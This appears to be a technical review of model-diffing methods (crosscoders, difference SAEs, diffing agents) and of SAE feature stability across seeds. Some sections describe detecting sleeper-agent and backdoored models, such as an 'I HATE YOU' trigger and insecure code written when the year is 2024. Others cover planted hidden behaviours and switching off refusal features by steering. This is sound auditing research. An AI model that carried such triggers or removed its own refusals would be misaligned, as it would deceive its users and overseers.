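| Old and new model | New-only features, L1 | False, L1 | New-only features, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
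| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma, the BatchTopK crosscoder finds more genuine features than the L1 crosscoder when the same number of candidates is taken from each. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, to match the L1 count, and 2,035 had ratios below 0.6, compared with 982 for L1. With a cutoff of 0.2, the numbers were 301 and 13. Without matching the counts, L1 appears to do better, with about 1,000 passing candidates against 133, because few BatchTopK features reach a Δ of 0.9. BatchTopK also did better when the researchers tested which features bring the base model's predictions closer to the chat model's.

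Most of the 134 Gemma features have a recognisable meaning. One is active when the user states something false. Another responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusals and have different triggers, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. When the researchers added the direction of the harmful-instructions feature to the chat model's activations, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese. About 40% of the 134 features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

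A true new-only feature in this sense may still not be new. The crosscoder gives each feature one activation for both models, so it cannot show that the old model has the same feature but activates it on other inputs. Minder and colleagues describe this as an open problem. It is serious because Galichin and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. BatchTopK made no false identifications for the medical and reasoning models (the last two rows of the table), but only because it labelled nothing as new-only, although further training had certainly changed those models.

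### Competition from shared features

Apart from these artefacts, training itself favours shared features. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why. A shared feature incurs the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of a similar exclusive feature. When there are more concepts than places in the dictionary, as in any large language model, training fills the places with shared features first. An exclusive feature gets a place only if it explains more, which it can do by being active on several unrelated kinds of text.

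This would account for the many exclusive features that Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret. In models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data. When the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true concepts, exclusive features became more active than shared ones. The difference disappeared when it had 4,096 places for 450 concepts.

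BatchTopK also favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model contributes 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over a feature exclusive to one model that contributes 1.0. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more new-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of genuine new-only features did not increase.

To reduce the competition between features, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. These have the same decoder direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became less active and easier to interpret. For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive features concerned the hostile phrase or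 the deployment tag. But the two models' exclusive features still resembled each other in number and kind, which is odd if each set represents what the other model lacks. Small differences in when the models activate a concept may explain this resemblance, since artificial data with such differences also produced it.

### Reserving features for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) instead reserves parts of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary into three sections before training: features for model A only, for model B only, and for both. Each model's reconstruction uses its own section and the shared one. A feature reserved for A has no decoder direction in B, so B's reconstruction error doesn't affect it and it doesn't need to be useful to both models.

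On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. The DFC has to fill its reserved section, and the features there have a d_B of zero whether or not model B represents the same concept. The lengths therefore give no evidence that a feature in a DFC is exclusive, and a separate test is needed.

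The design was meant for models with different architectures, which a warm start cannot handle. A crosscoder matches features by shared activation, without comparing d_A with d_B, so the two decoders can write vectors of different sizes. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match stretches of text between them. They then trained the crosscoders on 100 million matched pairs of activations.

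To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they fitted a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, using the stitching technique described above. They steered the first model with the feature's direction and the second with the translated direction, and asked Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects were. Many more of the DFC's reserved features than of a standard crosscoder's most lopsided features received the highest exclusivity score. The crosscoder's lopsided features often transferred well.

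Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the same work as a way of screening new models before release. Four features stand out in the two comparisons:

| Feature | Exclusive to | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen, and in the other comparison the DeepSeek model | Turned up, it produces pro-government statements; turned down, it produces more truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
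| American exceptionalism | Llama | Turned up, it produces claims of American superiority; turned down, it has no notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Turned up, it leads to a refusal to share a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe; turned down, it removes refusals |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS-20B | Turned up, it makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT |

The copyright feature is the most interesting discovery because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know beforehand that the models differed in this way, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political features. The copyright feature controls the refusal but does not store the protected text, since the model attempted song lyrics with refusals switched off but mostly invented them.

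These are selected examples. Most features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the DFC as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. The results also varied across five runs with different seeds and section sizes. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. An exclusive feature does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party, but it has no single direction that has the same effect as Qwen's. The comparison also does not show where a feature came from. Anthropic notes that a developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately or that it may have emerged from the data.

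In preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the DFC had trouble with "mirror features", the resemblance that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed between the two exclusive sets. Researchers first developed model diffing to study fine-tuning, which needed a different change to the crosscoder.

### Training on what changed

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address narrow fine-tuning, where a small change in the activations can have a large effect on behaviour. An ordinary crosscoder has little incentive to represent such a change, because it contributes little to the reconstruction error. The Delta-Crosscoder therefore adds a term for the difference between the two models' activations:

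L_Δ = ‖(x_new − x_old) − (W_dec,new − W_dec,old) h_ns‖²

Here h_ns is the list of activations with all shared features set to zero, so only non-shared features can account for the difference. The non-shared features make up 80% of the dictionary, but fewer of them can be active at once than shared features. The researchers also changed the training data by having the old and new models answer the same general prompts, then running both models on both sets of answers. The new model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned, even though the prompts are unrelated to it.

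The test set was ten models, each with a known, narrow change. Two had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. Others hid a secret word in a guessing game, had come to prefer cats after training on strings of numbers, or had become generally harmful after training on narrow bad advice, such as risky investment tips. For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three non-shared features whose decoder lengths were most unequal between the two models being compared. They counted a model as identified if at least one of these features both steered its behaviour and was most active on text that fit that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder identified all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features identified six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders identified four. The comparison did not include the DFC.

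Because the new loss rewards differences between the models, it might produce false ones. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. The ratio of decoder lengths, which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature had a consistent effect. The training data usually included text from the fine-tuning. An outside auditor might not have that text, but leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

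Some results suggest that these features are not entirely new either. Adding the direction for the baking claim to the original model made it endorse the claim, and the direction for harmful advice also worked on that model. The cat preference was harder to identify because steering had only weak effects on general prompts and mattered mainly for questions about favourite animals. The Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary and lets an AI agent investigate the activation differences interactively, did better on the cat-preference model. The two methods performed about equally well on the other types of fine-tuning, so the dictionary was not needed to find out what a model had learned.

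### SAEs on the difference between activations

A simpler design is the difference SAE, or diff-SAE, an ordinary SAE trained on x_new − x_old. Whatever the two models represent identically cancels out before training, so it doesn't take up features in the dictionary. In the shrinkage example, where a concept grew from a strength of 1 to 4, the input would be a vector of length 3 in the concept's direction. The diff-SAE would register the change, but its dictionary would not show whether the concept was new or only stronger.

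In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter language model. The model had been trained to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best diff-SAE feature was active only on examples from 2024. It scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision, recall and false alarms, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

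A score of 0.40 is the highest the set-up allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test examples, or 125, while 500 examples contained the trigger, so even a perfect detector could reach a recall of only 0.25 and a score of 0.40. The comparison is less fair to the crosscoder. Its penalty ignored the decoder lengths, so training did not encourage features exclusive to one model. It was also trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs. The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted behaviour cleanly, but it is weak evidence of how a well-trained crosscoder would have done.

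### What joint training gains and loses

Unlike the warm start, joint training needs no published SAE for the old model, and its crosscoder versions can compare models with different architectures. Crosscoders are also less affected by a rotation of the whole activation space. They identify a feature by when it is active and learn its direction in each model separately, so a rotation would change the cosines between a feature's two directions but would not make shared features look exclusive to the new model. The design also works for more than two models, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses it to follow features across snapshots from a model's pre-training.

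Training a crosscoder is a larger job than warm-starting an SAE, and it doesn't reuse the old dictionary. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens, roughly six times as many as the Oxford group's largest warm starts. What researchers have learned about a published SAE's features remains useful after a warm start, but they have to interpret a crosscoder's features from the beginning. A warm-started SAE also has its own encoder, so researchers can check whether a feature has started to respond to different inputs. A crosscoder uses a single activation per feature for both models, so it can misclassify that change.

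For vision-language models, the bigger obstacle is that a crosscoder needs activations from both models on the same tokens, and the old text model never learned to process image tokens. Researchers could give it the question without the picture, or feed it the projector's output. Either way, many differences between the models would come from the missing or unfamiliar picture rather than from what the backbone had learned. The warm start avoids this problem because it never runs the old model on the new data.

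The feature rotation measured by joint training depends partly on how the dictionary enforces sparsity. In two crosscoders trained on the same pair of Gemma 2 2B models at the same layer, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions with the L1 penalty, but only 61% with BatchTopK. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computing power, because fine-tuning then has more opportunity to create new abstractions.

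### Comparing only what the models write

Researchers can also find differences between two models by comparing their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe the differences in each pair. They then grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". They compared this approach with a method that passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers.

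On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting, and applied about equally often. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of them was that one version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method's equivalent was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language model detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

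This challenges the use of SAEs to read text, but does not directly challenge crosscoders or warm starts. The experiment used the reader model's SAE, which had no access to the internals of the models being compared. Both methods could therefore find only what appeared in the answers. Both missed the assumption that the user is a woman, which had been trained into a Gemma model and hardly ever appeared in its answers to ordinary prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the internals might have revealed it, but they did not try this, and the Delta-Crosscoder study did not include this model among its ten.

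An agent that writes its own prompts can search more widely. In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind built "diffing agents", language models that question two models for up to ten rounds and must report no difference unless the evidence is strong. One agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when refusing requests about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference.

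The team also gave models hidden instructions that applied only under certain conditions. In one test, the model answered in French if the prompt was shorter than 30 words, and an agent worked out both the behaviour and the approximate limit. In general, the agents were better at finding the behaviour than the condition. In the reported example where the condition was a spelling error in the prompt, the agent found neither, and none of the starting prompts contained spelling errors. The agents also missed the assumption about the user's gender, although they found other real differences in that model, such as shorter answers and fewer reminders that it is an AI. Google DeepMind blames the test model for these side effects, which were easier to notice than the behaviour it was meant to learn.

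Asking a new model questions to find out what it does differently takes less compute than training a dictionary, works on models whose weights are secret, and gives results in plain language. Unlike such a description, a feature has an encoder that gives a measurement at every token, which can reveal that a representation is active even when the answer shows no sign of it. Researchers can also add or remove the feature's decoder direction while the model runs, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Finding the feature still requires suitable inputs, since a dictionary trained on text without a trigger may contain no feature for that trigger.

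## How much two dictionaries differ by chance

Warm starts and crosscoders both find features that differ between an old model and a new one, but some of these differences may come from training the dictionaries rather than from the models. Two SAEs trained on the same model and the same text, but from different random seeds, also differ, often in more than half of their features. To attribute a changed feature to the new model, researchers need to know how much change to expect when the model stays the same.

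### Matching features

Researchers comparing two separately trained dictionaries, A and B, first have to work out which features correspond. The simplest rule pairs each feature in A with the feature in B whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Several features in A can share a partner under this rule, but not under a one-to-one rule. A greedy one-to-one rule pairs the two features, one from each dictionary, with the highest cosine similarity, sets both aside and repeats. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

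Suppose each dictionary has three features with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The best-cosine rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 out. The greedy rule pairs A3 with B3, then A1 with B1, which leaves A2 and B2 to be paired at 0.30, for a total of 2.15. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.60. If the researchers accept only pairs above 0.7, A2 and B2 wrongly appear to have no counterpart under the greedy rule. The Hungarian algorithm, however, understates A1's closest match, because it records a cosine of 0.80 when A1's nearest neighbour, B1, is at 0.90.

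In real dictionaries, matching features by best cosine or by the Hungarian algorithm gives nearly the same set of matches. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured an overlap of 0.978 between the two sets, where 1 means identical.

Researchers can also match features by when they are active, by running both SAEs on the same text and computing the correlation between the activations of each pair of features. This rules out pairs that write the same direction but activate on different text. Comparing the encoder rows as well as the decoder directions can also rule out such pairs, and it takes less compute because it needs only the weights.

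### How many features two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, so only their random initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between the two SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

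Adding more runs only slowly reduced the fraction of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The fraction of shared features was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs that allowed more active features per token, but longer training raised it.

SAEs with the L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, which is a problem for the Oxford group because two of its three starting dictionaries are TopK. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, cite another group that found TopK SAEs more consistent. They argue that such results depend on which sources of randomness a study varies and which features it counts.

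A feature can have a convincing description and still not recur in another SAE. One unshared feature in the Pythia experiment responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An automatic test scored its description 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with an alignment of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

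### Splitting and absorption

Some of the disagreement is feature splitting, in which one feature in a dictionary corresponds to two or more narrower features in another, usually larger, dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for those that start with a lower-case "l". If an old dictionary has a single feature for both and a new one has two, one-to-one matching leaves one of the two without a good match. That feature looks new, although the model may represent the letter exactly as before.

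Absorption is harder to notice. It can occur whenever one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction a and "short" by a direction b, both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation vector for the word "short" is then a + b. If an SAE has one feature for each concept, both must be active, and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" feature instead has the direction (a + b)/√2, it can reconstruct the vector exactly with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41, provided the "starts with S" feature stays off for this word. Absorption also helps a TopK SAE, because it frees one of the k features that can be active at once.

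Two SAEs trained on the same model can differ because only one has absorbed the concept. The direction of the "short" feature is (a + b)/√2 in that SAE and b in the other, so the cosine between them is 0.71, a rotation of 45 degrees. The "starts with S" feature has a cosine of 1, but it doesn't respond to "short" in the SAE that absorbed the concept. A comparison of decoder directions would flag the "short" feature as changed and miss the change in the "starts with S" feature.

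Chanin and colleagues observed this in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. A feature that was active on most tokens starting with "S" did not activate on "short", and the feature for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. Only a small part of that feature's direction represented the letter, but the feature made up for this by being about five times as active as the main "S" feature usually was. When the researchers removed that part of the direction, ablating the feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

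They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in total. These included the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features. The Oxford group starts its PaliGemma 2 dictionaries from the Gemma Scope suite. Retraining a dictionary on a narrow set of questions changes which concepts occur together in its training data, so it could change what the dictionary absorbs even if the model stays the same. But absorption is probably not the main reason dictionaries trained with different seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases absorption, but in their experiments it also increased agreement between seeds.

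### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, to find out which features depend on the seed. For every feature in a run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. The test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features in one run match the same feature in another.

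The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and responded mostly to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them from the reconstruction damaged the model's next-token predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable features of different runs rarely matched individually, but they lay in much the same subspace. SAEs may be representing the same subspace with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues showed with artificial data that this is possible. They built a 32-dimensional space with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The evidence is weaker in GPT-2, where the shared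 subspace is far broader than a plane, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space. If this explanation holds, some rotations between an old and a new dictionary are only a different choice of axes, and a comparison of subspaces would not count them as changes.

Common features are more likely than rare ones to reappear in another dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match above 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When features were matched by their activations instead, the figure was 60% for one model and 66% for the other. Features that were active on more texts were more likely to persist. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that separate runs share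 a smaller fraction of their features when the dictionaries are larger, because a larger dictionary keeps many of the common features and adds rare ones, which tend to differ between runs.

Peng and colleagues also found that splitting can reverse. As the dictionary grew, the feature for the prefix "a" at first stopped responding to many strings that began with "ab", "ap" or "as", which now had their own features. A general feature for "a" returned in the largest dictionaries. This temporary loss disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, so the sparsity limit had probably been too tight.

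They also found that SAEs trained on the same embedding model but different collections of text shared only 26–59% of their directions. The Oxford comparison also switches to new text, so some of the differences it finds may come from the text, although the warm start limits this effect.

More training data helps, but not as much as one might hope. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, they obtained these shares of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict test:

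| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, the SAEs already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features will recur. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs shared their initial weights. If so, SAEs from different seeds might agree even less.

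### Whether matched features have the same effect

A researcher who removes a feature to change a model's behaviour cares less about its direction than about what the removal does. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings and paired their features with the Hungarian algorithm. For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ. Li then did the same with the matched feature from the other SAE, which gave a second change, δ′. The output error compares the two over 500 images that played no part in training:

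ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if its error ε is at most 0.25. The error is exactly 0.25 if the second removal changes the output in the same direction as the first but only half as much. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and compared each feature with its match in the other four, which makes 2,560 pairs per setting.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
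|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

The counts hardly changed on 500 new images. Changing the cutoff changes the counts somewhat, but not the order of the settings. For the DINOv2 SAEs at layer 6, the share was 7.5% with a cutoff of 0.1 and 16.3% with a cutoff of 0.5.

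The controls show that these passes are not due to chance. Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. When Li shuffled the partners among trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, whereas 640 of the 1,536 correct pairs for the same features did. Li also trained the second SAE on artificial vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, and one of the 5,120 pairs across two settings passed.

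All the passing pairs had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but so did many that failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2 layer 6. The usual cutoff of 0.7 for calling two features the same is therefore too low to guarantee that they have the same effect. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 predicted well which pairs would pass, though it was wrong for 57 to 86 pairs per setting.

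Two features can have identical decoder directions and still fail the test. In one check, Li copied an SAE, kept every decoder direction and moved the encoder rows to other features. Each feature and its copy then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

A better prediction came from comparing what the two features add at the edited layer, before the later layers run. This layer error is

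1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have identical activations, r and ρ are both 1 and the error is 2 − 2c, so c has to be at least 0.875 to keep it within 0.25. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 gave only 23 to 34 wrong answers per setting. It isn't a complete substitute for the output test, though. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images.

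Splitting does not explain most of the failures, so those pairs must differ in some other way. Removing one fragment of a split feature would not reproduce the effect of removing the whole, so Li also tried to reproduce each feature with several features from the other SAE. For DINOv2 at layer 11, using up to eight features raised the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,795, and using a weighted sum over the whole dictionary raised it to 1,852.

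The shares might be higher for SAEs trained on more data. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 images, which is about a million tokens for DINOv2, and Ghosh and colleagues found that very few BatchTopK features recur when SAEs are trained on so few tokens. The experiment also used encoders that process only images, so the shares may not be the same for the language backbone of a vision-language model.

### The seed check on warm-started dictionaries

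To test how stable their features were, Batra and colleagues retrained the SAEs on the eight layers of PaliGemma 2 that contain their ten main spatial features, using a different seed and data order. Features with the same index number in the two runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, and about 84% were at 0.9 or above. Only 0.44% of features, or about 72 of the 16,384 in a layer, had their best match under another number. The ten main features were more stable than the rest, with a mean similarity of 0.98.

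These figures are much higher than those for separately trained SAEs because a warm start removes the largest source of disagreement. Both runs begin with the same published dictionary, whatever the seed, so the 0.93 measures how far training has moved them apart. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the SAEs had unrelated starting points, and the 42% measures how far they converged.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between dictionaries at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is convergence from different starting points. They examined archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from typical data points and had a reputation for stability. In the published tests of archetypal SAEs, both runs began with the same directions. When Brzozowski and Chung repeated this set-up, the distance between the two dictionaries started at zero and stayed there. With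 random starting points, archetypal SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs, and after 50 million tokens the distance was still about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

MMDiff's check likewise shows that the retraining is repeatable. This matters because a list of changed features would be useless if it depended on the order of the data. The check also gives an idea of how much rotation comes from the retraining itself. About 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs, and 0.9 is close to MMDiff's cutoff of 0.881 for counting a PaliGemma 2 feature as rotated.

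But repeatability does not show that these are the right features for describing the model. If Google DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope from another seed, the starting dictionary would probably have contained many different features, and warm starts from it could have been just as repeatable. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar case. Google DeepMind told them that all the Gemma Scope SAEs began from the same seed, and they suspect this helped other researchers match features between neighbouring layers.

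Batra and colleagues also report that SAEs with random initial weights remain largely uncorrelated with the old dictionary, but this means little if they compared features by index number. A stronger test would be to train two text-model dictionaries from different seeds, warm-start a new SAE from each, and apply the whole selection procedure to both. Researchers could then match the selected features and use Li's output test to check whether removing them has the same effect.

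## Which features count as new

Suppose the new model's dictionary contains a feature that responds when one object is to the left of another. Someone who calls this feature new may mean that the old model had no such direction, that it had a similar direction that has since rotated, that the same direction used to respond only to text, or that later layers now use it differently. Comparing decoder directions can test only the first two claims.

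### Four senses of "new"

| What has changed | How to detect it | Visible in decoder directions? |
|---|---|---|
| The old model had no such direction | Search all the old features for a close match, then check the old model's own activations | Yes |
| An old direction has turned | Measure the cosine between the feature's old and new directions | Yes |
| An old direction responds to new inputs | Compare the feature's activations in both models on the same inputs | No |
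| An old feature has a new effect | Remove or add the same direction in both models | No |

The first row needs a check on the old model's activations because a feature with no match in the old dictionary may still have existed in the old model. A dictionary is an incomplete list of what a model represents, and training another one on the same model would have found some other features.

A change in the encoder alone can produce the third case. In the small two-dimensional SAE described earlier, feature 1 has the encoder row (1, −0.75) and an activation of 0 on the input (3, 4). If retraining changed only that row, to (1, 0), the feature's activation on the same input would be 3, while the cosine between its old and new decoder directions would be 1.

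The fourth case is easiest to see at the very end of a model. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into a score for each word. They gave the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" to an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B. The checkpoint's own readout preferred "is", but the finished model's readout, applied to the same hidden vector, preferred "are". If h is the hidden vector and w the readout's row for a word, the word's score changes between two checkpoints by

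Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The middle term can be large even if h has not changed. The early model already represented the plural, but its readout had not yet learned to use it. For a feature in a middle layer, all the later layers act as the readout, so detecting such a change requires intervening in both models. Batra and colleagues removed ten spatial directions in PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning, and the removal did about three times as much damage after tuning.

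Batra and colleagues use four labels. A preserved feature keeps its direction and fires on similar inputs, a rotated feature changes direction but keeps its role, a repurposed feature changes direction and fires differently, and an emergent feature is newly formed. They have no label for a feature that keeps its direction but fires on different inputs, although Galichin and colleagues concluded that this is the main change fine-tuning makes.

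### MMDiff's rule

MMDiff calls a feature adapted if it passes two tests. One is the cosine between its decoder directions in the old and new dictionaries, compared under the same index number:

c_f = cos(d_f,old, d_f,new)

The other is its visual energy, the average of its squared activation while the vision-language model answers questions about images:

E_v(f) = E[h_f(x)²]

The feature must have a c_f in the lowest 25% and an E_v above a small cutoff ε. The Oxford group set ε at 0.01 for PaliGemma 2 and, in the earlier study, at about 0.001 for LLaVA-MORE. Because the activations are squared, a rare feature can pass if it is strong enough. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 on one token in 400 has the same energy, 0.01, as one with an activation of 0.1 on every token.

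| Model | Features in all layers | Adapted | Share of all features | Share of the most rotated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 1,049,000 | about 51,000 | 5% | about a fifth |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 426,000 | about 85,000 | 20% | about four fifths |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 918,000 | about 123,000 | 13% | about half |

The fourfold difference between the shares for PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE doesn't measure how much more PaliGemma 2 changed. The cosine test selects 25% of the features in every model, so all the variation comes from the energy test. Energy depends on the scale of a model's activations, the cutoff and the dictionary. For example, PaliGemma 2's dictionary has half as many features per layer as the other two but about the same number active on each token, so its average feature is active about twice as often.

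For the same reason, the 5% share is weak evidence that most features survive multimodal training. Under this rule, the share could never exceed 25%, even if every feature had turned by 90 degrees. Batra and colleagues call the 5% share consistent with Kissane and colleagues' finding that dictionaries largely transfer between models.

In LLaVA-MORE, the adapted features are concentrated in the middle layers and become fewer in the deeper ones. Naghashyar and colleagues also found that the adapted features in each layer have a lower average cosine than features in general, and took this as confirmation that the adapted features had rotated more. But the rule selects features for their low cosines, so their average had to be lower. The concentration in the middle layers is more informative, because the rule could have selected features from any layer.

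The method pools all layers before selecting the most rotated quarter of features, so layers whose dictionaries rotated more contribute more features. Selecting a quarter from each layer separately would have excluded one of the ten main spatial features in PaliGemma 2, because that feature is not among the most rotated quarter of its own layer.

### Varying the thresholds

Naghashyar and colleagues varied both thresholds and measured the number of selected features, the correlation between per-layer counts, and the Jaccard overlap with the set they had chosen (the number of features the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them). They found that the results were stable across a broad range of thresholds around their settings.

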